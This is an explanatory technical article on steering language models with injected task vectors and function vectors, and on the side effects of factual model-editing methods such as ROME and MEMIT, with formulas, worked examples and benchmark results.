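# Side effects of steering language models with injected task representations

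## What an injected task representation is and what counts as a side effect

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next; software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. People usually change a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt or by training the model further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed when the model runs. Activation steering instead alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. In 2023 two research groups applied this idea to tasks, showing that when a prompt contains a few worked examples, the model forms an internal vector that represents the task, and that inserting this vector while the model processes another prompt makes it perform the task without any examples. The technique is appealing as a means of control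 because it needs no further training and is easy to switch off. It is less clear how much else changes along with the task, and measuring that requires first deciding which changes are intended.

### From prompt to answer

In-context learning is when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "happy → sad, early → late, big →", a capable model continues with "small", even though the prompt contains only two examples and no instruction to give opposites.

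The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let every word and every arrow in the prompt be one token. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta), and this vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms each position by itself. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), both kinds of part add their output to the vector that is already there instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds to it stays unless a later layer removes it. At the last token the bookkeeping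 looks like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state (the content of the residual stream after layer $\ell$), $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

The last token in the antonym prompt is an arrow, which carries no information about opposites or size. Only attention heads can bring the rule and the word "big" to the arrow's position from elsewhere in the prompt. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can add another vector to it, much as if another head had produced it.

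### Task vectors, function vectors and behaviour vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the whole hidden state at the final arrow after a middle layer. They ended the example prompt with a dummy word so that the saved state would not contain the word being asked about. For antonyms, the prompt would be "happy → sad, early → late, plum →". They then ran the model on a bare prompt such as "big →" and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the saved one. The model kept most of the accuracy it had with the examples in the prompt. They call the saved state a *task vector*.

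Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied the same question at about the same time and looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token. Only a few stood out, and they used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model. To get the antonym *function vector*, they averaged each chosen head's output over many antonym prompts and summed the averages. They then added this vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt. Here, "task representation" means either a task vector or a function vector, and "injection" means putting one into a running model.

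The two groups did different things to the hidden state. With $\theta$ for the task vector, $v$ for the function vector and $\alpha$ for a number that sets the strength:

$$\text{replacing: } h_\ell \leftarrow \theta \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Replacing the arrow's state deletes everything it held up to that layer. Heads in later layers can still retrieve the word "big" from its own position, but any information gathered only at the arrow is lost. Adding to the state keeps the old content but shifts it, and requires choosing a strength $\alpha$.

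It is not yet known what a model does with an injected vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector works like a single representative example in the prompt. A natural further guess is that injection puts the model into the state it would have reached from real examples. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested that guess for function vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and present-to-past conversion in a Qwen model. They shuffled the example answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then measured the gain from replacing the hidden states at one layer and every later layer with those from the matching unshuffled prompt. Replacing the state at only the first of those layers gave less than 2% of that gain. Adding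 the function vector at the same place gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between the two states, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that length.

Shih and colleagues studied one task per model and chose layers where adding worked well, so their result does not overturn Hendel and colleagues' success with replacement at other layers and in other models. But it is evidence against the idea that injection faithfully transplants a task representation, at least for function vectors. In a further test, they added the vector and subtracted it again some layers later. Early subtraction removed the effect on the task, so there was no sign that the push had quickly turned into a lasting "antonym mode" elsewhere in the model. The push had to be tens of times larger than the natural one, which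 is a reason to check the rest of the model's behaviour carefully.

Much of the evidence on side effects comes from a related kind of vector, the *behaviour vector*. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes how to make one. To steer a model towards honesty, researchers collect hidden states from prompts that instruct the model to be honest and from prompts that instruct it to lie, then subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and adding it with a negative strength weakens it (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are also common targets. A behaviour vector strengthens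 or weakens a trait across many kinds of prompts, whereas an antonym vector has a right answer for each word, so findings about one kind may not hold for the other.

Papers don't always use these names as defined above. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, uses "function vector" for the mean difference between hidden states from prompts with examples and from prompts without them, which is the method for computing a behaviour vector, applied to a task. "Task vector" also has an older meaning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) coined it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* for a model's weights after further training on a task minus its weights before. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are reusing the term. The distinction matters when reading a paper because adding a weight difference alters the model itself, while an injected hidden state disappears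 at the end of the run. Here, "task vector" always means the hidden state.

### Scope, and the ideal intervention

The vocabulary for judging such interventions comes from factual editing, which changes one fact that a model states, usually by altering a few of its weights. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the *scope* of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the scope includes rewordings of the question and "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?". Inputs just inside or just outside the scope are the difficult cases. For example, after an edit about the class of the warship USS Lawrence, a question about the class of USS Sumner looks almost the same but should keep its old answer.

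Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, write the ideal as a rule with two cases. Carried over to injection, with $f$ for the original model, $f_v$ for the model with vector $v$ injected, $S$ for the scope and $t(x)$ for the answer that the task requires on input $x$, it becomes:

$$f_v(x) = \begin{cases} t(x) & \text{if } x \in S \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \end{cases}$$

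Ideally, the changed model gives the new output on every input in scope and the original model's output on all others. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which edits facts by steering hidden states, treats preserving the other outputs as a constraint, so no gain inside the scope can make up for a change outside it. Actual methods fall short of this ideal, and researchers measure how far in three ways. *Efficacy* is how often the intervention has its intended effect on the prompts it was built for (editing papers often say "reliability"). *Generalization* is how often the effect appears on other inputs within the scope, such as paraphrases. *Locality*, which some papers call specificity, is the extent to which outputs outside the scope stay the same.

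Locality is the score that bears on side effects, but it is easy to overinterpret. It compares the changed model with the original without checking whether either is correct, so a wrong answer that stays the same counts as preserved. The version that Yao and colleagues define checks only whether the model's prediction is the same, so a model that has become much less sure of its answer still gets a perfect score. There are also far too many inputs outside the scope to test them all. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that researchers instead test a sample chosen in advance. Every published locality score therefore depends partly on the sample used.

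Locality is close to meaningless unless efficacy is reported with it, because an intervention that does nothing has perfect locality. Yao and colleagues compared editing methods on GPT-J using a standard set of test edits. One method left 94% of the unrelated answers unchanged but produced the new answer for only 13% of the edits. Another, which retrained selected layers, produced the new answer almost every time but preserved only 1% of the unrelated answers.

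### Choosing a scope for a task

When an edit changes a simple fact, such as who the prime minister is, it is mostly clear from the fact itself which questions should have new answers. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, but for simple facts the doubt is mainly about borderline questions.

An antonym vector changes which task the model performs without making any new fact true, so someone has to decide on which prompts they want that change. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to GPT-J on sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", and the model produced the antonym about half the time. They count this as evidence that the vector works in unfamiliar settings, and for their purpose it is. For a user who wanted opposites in a word list and no other changes to the model, the same output is an unwanted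 side effect. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task in the prompt while injecting the task vector of another, and the model mostly performed the injected task. This is a success if the aim is to learn what controls the output, but a concern if the prompt was supposed to determine the task.

The vector does not determine which of these readings applies. The added term $\alpha v$ is the same for a word list and for a medical question. Its effect may vary, because later layers process the sum differently for different inputs, but it has no condition that would turn it off wherever it is added. When Todd and colleagues let the model write longer passages, they added the vector at the prompt's last token and again for every token that followed. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the one word the sentence called for and then continued in French.

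Any limit therefore has to come from outside the vector. One option is a *scope detector*, a test run on each input that decides whether to apply the intervention. In a simple version used by Scialanga and colleagues, the method steers the model only if a numerical representation of the input lies within a set distance of the centre of a group of example prompts. Increasing the distance catches more paraphrases, but also more prompts unrelated to the edit. Someone still has to work out the right scope and supply examples of it, because this kind of detector only enforces the scope those examples set.

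### Failures and side effects

Once there is a scope, two kinds of bad outcome separate. If an input is in scope and the model does not give the new output, the injection has failed to work. If an input is out of scope and the output changes, that is a side effect. The same output can move from one column to the other when the scope changes, as these invented outputs for the antonym vector show:

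| Prompt | Output with the vector | Scope: bare word lists | Scope: any prompt about a word's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big →" | "small" | works | works |
| "big →" | "large" | failure | failure |
| "The word big can be understood as a synonym for" | "small" | side effect | works |
| "The capital of France is" | "London" | side effect | side effect |

Much of the literature on unreliable steering is about failures to produce the intended effect, rather than side effects on other behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built behaviour vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the desired effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on single inputs. *Steering off Course* (2025) counts how often task vectors and function vectors recover given fractions of the performance that a model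 reaches with five examples in its prompt. This count does not measure how the vectors affect unrelated prompts.

The two problems can also differ a good deal in size, which a single error rate would hide. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) studies factual editing in models that handle both images and text. Among edits that worked on the original request, 28.6% did not carry over to variants within the scope, 7.2% leaked to inputs outside it, and 2% did both.

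Behaviour vectors complicate the definition, because researchers often add them on every prompt, which leaves no inputs outside the scope. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, therefore compare behaviours instead of inputs. They call the change in the steered behaviour the *self-effect* and the change in any other behaviour a *cross-effect*, and they define side effects as cross-effects. They include a vector only if it shifts the behaviour it targets in the intended direction. Of the 67 behaviours they studied, 52 passed this test in two of the models and 47 in the third. The test excludes vectors that do not work, but those vectors could still change other behaviours, and the study would not record it.

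Side effects in this sense can occur even in a reply that otherwise gives the user what they wanted. Ong and colleagues cite the example that steering a model towards concise answers can make it seem less expert. Task representations can cause this kind of side effect as well as errors on unrelated prompts. A locality test, which checks only unrelated prompts, can catch a model producing an antonym when nobody asked for one, but it will miss a paragraph of unrequested French that follows the right word.

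## What factual editing changes besides the fact

Factual editing offers a standard for judging injection because researchers have studied its side effects in detail and built tests for them. Much of that work concerns two methods from 2022, ROME and MEMIT, which write new facts into a model's weights. Newer editors outperform both, but the same problems still occur: errors about neighbouring facts, consequences of the new fact that are missing or spread too far, loss of general ability, and performance that declines as edits accumulate. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from changes to weights, not from task representations or behaviour vectors.

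### How ROME writes one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They ran the model on 1,000 factual statements normally, then with random noise added to the subject's name, and then with the noise but with one hidden state restored to its normal value. A state matters for the fact if restoring it brings back the right answer. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the perceptron's output in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

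They concluded that a middle-layer perceptron works somewhat like a lookup table. Its first half turns the subject into a vector $k$, the key. Its second half is a matrix $W$ that turns the key into a value, $Wk$, which carries information about the subject into the residual stream. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes $W$ in a single layer, which in GPT-J is layer 6 by default, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). To move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, it takes three steps:

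1. Find the key. The method runs the model on "the Louvre" preceded by various short random texts and averages the keys at the last token of the name. Call the average $k_*$.
2. Find the value. It searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model continue "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Rome" when it replaces the perceptron's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Louvre is a", so that the Louvre remains a museum.
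3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ retrieves exactly $v_*$, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is estimated from Wikipedia. The added matrix is rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to detect the edited layer.

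The formula also shows where side effects can come from. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

This is the push that makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, multiplied by a number that measures how much $k$ resembles the Louvre's key. The number is 1 for the Louvre and close to 0 for subjects with very different keys. An edit is therefore roughly limited to its subject, unlike an injected vector, though subjects with similar keys still receive part of the push. The scaling also doesn't distinguish between questions about the Louvre. The model reads from left to right, so in "The Louvre opened in the year" it computes the key before it reaches "opened in the year". The full push applies, and other facts about the Louvre survive only if $v_*$ happens to preserve them.

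### How MEMIT writes thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extends it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. For each new fact, MEMIT first finds a vector $\delta$ that produces the new answer when added to the subject's hidden state, after layer 8 in GPT-J. Adding $\delta$ is an injection for a single fact. MEMIT then spreads the change over the weights of layers 3 to 8, so that the model produces $\delta$ itself when the subject appears.

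It does so one layer at a time. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of $\delta$, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, this amounts to equal portions. Within each layer, the weight change for the whole batch is

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys of the new facts, $R$ holds what each value still lacks, and $C_0$ represents the associations already stored. A larger $C_0$ protects old facts at the expense of new ones. ROME forces an exact match for its one fact, while MEMIT settles for a compromise.

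### One edit and six tests

Two test sets supply most of the evidence. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, contains 21,919 records built around false statements, such as one that puts the Louvre in Rome. False statements make the test harder, because the model starts out finding them unlikely. RippleEdits, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, covers facts connected to the edit. For the Louvre, the tests could look like this:

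| What is tested | Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Louvre is in the city of" | Rome | CounterFact |
| Paraphrase | "To visit the Louvre, tourists travel to" | Rome | CounterFact |
| Neighbouring subject | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Paris, as before | CounterFact |
| Same subject, another relation | "The Louvre opened as a museum in the year" | 1793, as before | RippleEdits |
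| Alias | "The Musée du Louvre is in the city of" | Rome | RippleEdits |
| Two-step inference | "The river that runs through the city of the Louvre is the" | Tiber | RippleEdits |

An edit's scope is larger than it looks. In the last row, the answer changes from Seine to Tiber, although the edit was not about rivers. A method that changed only the first two answers would leave the model's answers inconsistent.

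### Spill onto neighbouring facts

CounterFact's neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still gives the old, correct answer a higher probability than the new one. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME lowered this score from 83.0% to 78.9%, while making the new fact more probable than the old one in almost every edit and in 99% of paraphrases. Ordinary further training on the new fact lowered the score much further, to 10.3%.

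Like other locality scores, however, this one misses cases where the model becomes less sure of the right answer but still prefers it. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the probabilities of the old and new answers, which fell from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points. By that measure, the model's preference for the right answer fell by more than a quarter, while the locality score fell by four points.

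Editing can also affect facts unrelated to the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu et al., 2024) measured perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability, across a network of about 30,000 facts. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, perplexity rose sharply on facts directly linked to an edit, and about 70% as much on facts with no link to one. MEMIT's average changes were tiny by comparison. But averages can hide damage to individual facts, and by the paper's count even the best existing editor severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts.

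### Ripple effects that fail or go too far

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Across three groups of edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered an average of about 38% of two-step questions after ROME edits and 35–39% after MEMIT edits. Accuracy was lower on simple logical consequences (if the Louvre is in Rome, it is also in Italy), at 26.5% for ROME and 29% for MEMIT. Only aliases were easy, with at least 87% correct for every method and model.

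After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about other properties of the same subject, which should not have changed. The figure for MEMIT was 39.1%. CounterFact had shown a loss of under three points for ROME on the same model. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since RippleEdits looks for the right answer in generated text and CounterFact compares two probabilities. The algebra above also predicts a difference, because an edit to the Louvre applies only a fraction of its push to the Eiffel Tower but all of it to other questions about the Louvre.

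Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found that the model had kept its old answer in only 20–27% of them. In the rest, its answer was evasive, wrong or irrelevant. They also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on average on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. The models could evidently work out more of a new fact's consequences than they did after a ROME edit, so limited reasoning ability can't fully explain ROME's failures.

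Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the explanation in how models store facts. For each fact they computed a gradient, which lists how strongly a small change in each weight would raise or lower the probability of the answer. They then measured the similarity of two facts as

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

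where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $\theta$ the weights. A high value means that the two facts depend on the weights in similar ways. In tests with ROME and MEMIT, the correlation between this similarity and how well a related fact updated reached 0.85.

This measure does not depend on logic, and some of the resulting errors are odd. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" and answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. Edits made in one language often failed to show up in another, even in a bilingual Chinese-English model.

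Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation. Their appendix also reports no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same. GradSim helps predict which answers will change as intended, but it does not yet explain why so many other facts about the subject go wrong.

### Lost abilities and accumulating edits

An edit can also harm abilities unrelated to facts about its subject. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editors to three models and tested eight skills, including arithmetic reasoning, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. With ROME, performance fluctuated and drifted downwards as they made more edits. With MEMIT and MEND, it mostly fell as the batches of edits grew.

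In the most extreme case, a single edit with Knowledge Neurons, a method that alters a few selected neurons, brought LLaMA-1's scores close to zero on every task. The result shows how fragile a model can be when less than 1% of its weights change, but it is weak evidence about editors that work. In Meng and colleagues' CounterFact tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the original in only 28.7% of cases after a Knowledge Neurons edit, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

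Gu and colleagues attribute the harm to weight changes that are larger than the fact requires. Their method, RECT, keeps only the entries of the update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This reduced the harm considerably while keeping over 94% of editing performance.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed up to 2,000 CounterFact facts in the same model, one after another, and repeatedly tested earlier edits, neighbouring facts and four language tasks. At first, ROME almost always made each new edit successfully, but the model's recall of neighbouring facts worsened and it began to lose earlier edits. Then, abruptly, new edits failed, old ones vanished and the model could no longer do the language tasks. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME, and after about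 1,400 with MEMIT on GPT-J.

When a model edited with ROME collapsed, a single edit was often the cause. Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to a fresh model, and the fresh model collapsed too. These edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, models collapsed only after many edits had accumulated.

Whether facts are edited in one batch or one after another matters as much as how many are edited. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J with MEMIT in a single batch. The new answer became more likely than the old one for 98.9% of them, and the neighbourhood score fell substantially, from 83.5% to 73.7%, but did not collapse. In a batch, the method can balance all the new facts against each other, while each separate edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already disturbed. Injection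 avoids this accumulated disturbance because it doesn't change the weights.

### What newer editors have improved

The results so far date from 2022 to 2024. Since then, the clearest progress has been in general ability after many edits. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with a range of editing methods. It measured general ability as the average over five tests, including school mathematics, translation and a broad knowledge exam. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

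| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

AlphaEdit confines each weight change to directions that should not affect a sample of stored knowledge, yet it preserved only 15.8% of the answers outside the edit's scope. LocFT-BF and KLOD both retrain a single matrix in one layer. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and it penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other possible answers. KLOD almost fully preserved general ability and kept by far the most answers outside the scope unchanged, but more than half of them still changed. On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, it preserved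 only 29.5% of them.

KLOD also shows a trade-off between locality and success on paraphrases. When Jeong and colleagues continued each edit until the new answer was almost certain, success on paraphrases rose from 47% to 62%, but locality fell from 45% to 19%. They got much better results on zsRE, an older set of question-and-answer facts, where locality was 86% after 3,000 edits and still around 60% after 150,000.

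Editing methods also handle ripple effects better now, partly because they edit a fact's consequences along with the fact itself. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen et al., 2025) uses logical rules to list facts that follow from the edit, asks the model to fill in the details, and then edits those facts too. On Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's score on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%, but lowered the success rate of the original edit from 99.8% to 90%. MEMIT still preserved only 42% of the other facts about the subject, up from 38%.

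Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of related facts updated as they should, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went wrong. These errors were more common where the facts to be preserved lay close together in the model's internal space.

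Huang and colleagues' own method, JNO, plans the changes to a neighbourhood of facts together and skips the roughly 4% of edits that look unlikely to succeed. They gave every editor the neighbouring facts along with the edit, so their results are not directly comparable with Cohen and colleagues'. Even with that help, JNO preserved only 72% of the other facts about the subject on Llama 3 8B, against 59% for the runner-up, the hidden-state method SAKE, and 36% for ROME.

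### Scores that flatter editors

Some of the tests are too easy to pass. CounterFact's original scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can succeed without ever producing the new answer. They can also make a badly damaged model look mediocre. After 10,000 edits made one at a time with ROME, GPT-J scored about 50% on efficacy, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, which is what a model would score by choosing between the two answers at random.

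zsRE has a different weakness. Its locality question concerns a fact drawn at random, which is unlikely to lie near the edit. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly before editing and between 23% and 25% after it, whichever editor they used. On CounterFact, several of the same editors did severe damage to neighbouring subjects. KLOD's much better locality on zsRE is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

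The form of the question can also make an editing method look more effective than it is. Gupta and colleagues edited facts in zsRE's question form and then asked the model to complete an ordinary sentence about the same fact. The model failed about 70% of the time. In one case, the edit changed the answer to a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth to 1904, but the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

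Many evaluations also use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer before checking each later one. In real use, the model builds on its own output, so one wrong token can spoil the rest. Jeong and colleagues use teacher forcing for their main results, but they note earlier evidence that it overstates success, so they repeated their tests with freely generated answers and found similar behaviour.

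Some benchmark flaws make edits look less successful than they were. Dong and colleagues point out that RippleEdits takes the intermediate steps of its questions from Wikidata, a public database. If a model places a university in a different city from the one Wikidata gives, it can reason correctly from an edit about someone's education and still be marked wrong on the question about that person's location.

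RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their test doesn't check this. This gap is the hardest to close because no one has an automatic way to decide which distant facts an edit should change.

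## Extracting and injecting a task representation

Measuring the side effects of injection first requires a vector that works. To make one, researchers must choose which prompts to use, which of the model's activations to copy, and where and how strongly to inject them. This has turned out to be harder than it appeared in the original papers. All the results below concern task representations, not behaviour vectors.

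### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues build and inject the antonym function vector in seven steps:

1. Collect prompts that each contain ten pairs of opposites and a new word, such as "happy → sad, early → late, …, big →". Keep only those on which the model ranks the right answer first.
2. Run the model on these prompts and record what each attention head adds to the residual stream at the last token. Average each head's output over the prompts.
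3. Make a second set of prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "happy → late, early → sad, …, big →". The format stays the same, but the examples no longer show a rule.
4. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output at the last token with that head's average from step 2. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's *causal indirect effect*.
5. Do this for every head, on many shuffled prompts and for many tasks. Rank the heads by their average effect and keep the top few.
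6. Add up the averages from step 2 for the heads that remain. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
7. Choose a layer, a token position and a strength, and add the vector to the hidden state there when the model runs on a new prompt.

In symbols, steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 are:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

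$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{\text{prompts}}{\text{mean}}\ \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$, $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer $y$ on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, and $A$ is the set of selected heads. The average indirect effect (AIE) is averaged over each task's shuffled prompts and then over the tasks.

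A head scores well in step 4 only if its output makes the right answer more likely, so being active during the task is not enough. The shuffled examples help identify heads that carry the rule, because the format is already in the prompt. On a bare prompt, which lacks both the rule and the format, a head that carried only the format might score well.

The ranking averages over all tasks, so the same heads are used for antonyms and capital cities, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues used more heads in larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also found that only a few heads have a measurable effect. The search selected the same heads when it copied outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, so they are not specific to one format.

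### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has three heads, and a researcher tests two tasks with two shuffled prompts each. On the first antonym prompt, the model gives "small" a probability of 0.04. Replacing head A's output raises that probability to 0.10, so the causal indirect effect is 0.06. The researcher fills in the rest of the table in the same way.

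| Head | Effect on two antonym prompts | Effect on two capital-city prompts | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.00, 0.01 | −0.01, 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researcher keeps heads A and B. If hidden states had only three numbers, and the two heads' average outputs on antonym prompts were (0.2, −0.1, 0.0) and (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), the function vector would be

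$$v = (0.2,\,-0.1,\,0.0) + (0.1,\,0.3,\,-0.2) = (0.3,\,0.2,\,-0.2)$$

Let the arrow's state on the prompt "big →" be (1.0, −0.5, 2.0). Adding the vector at strength 1 gives (1.3, −0.3, 1.8), and at strength 4 it gives (2.2, 0.3, 1.2). The scaled vector is about 18% as long as the original state at strength 1 and 72% as long at strength 4.

Head B contributes more to this vector than head A does, even though head B has a smaller effect on antonyms. The ranking determines which heads go into the sum but doesn't weight them.

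### Choosing the layer, position and strength

Researchers usually add the vector at the last token, because the model predicts the next word from there. Todd and colleagues added it about a third of the way up, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, with a strength of 1. The effect dropped sharply when they added it in late layers. They interpreted this as a sign that the vector triggers computation in the layers above it, which would explain why it fails when few layers are left.

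They also converted function vectors directly into word probabilities. The vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so at least part of it seems to favour the names of capitals whatever the prompt is about, which could be one source of side effects. But favouring certain words doesn't fully explain how the vectors work. With a new antonym vector built to match only the top 100 words of the original, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%.

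In later work, researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result. The best result shows how well a vector can work, but it overstates how well the vector would work on new questions if the researchers chose the layer and strength using the test questions. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the layer on a separate set of questions.

### Other ways to make the vector

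The function vector has several rivals, which differ in what they copy and in how much work they take.

| Method | What goes into the new prompt | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Sum of selected heads' average outputs, added | Many prompts and a search over heads |
| Task vector | Hidden state from a prompt with examples, as a replacement | One prompt and a search over layers |
| Mean difference | Average state with examples minus average state without, added | Two sets of prompts |
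| Per-prompt function vector | Sum of selected heads' outputs on one prompt, added | One prompt, once the heads are known |
| Trained vector | Numbers found by training, added | Questions with known answers and a training run |

Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors on 18 tasks in seven models. The vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. When they made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy words, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, so the choice of prompt matters fairly little. However, every answer in their tests was a single token.

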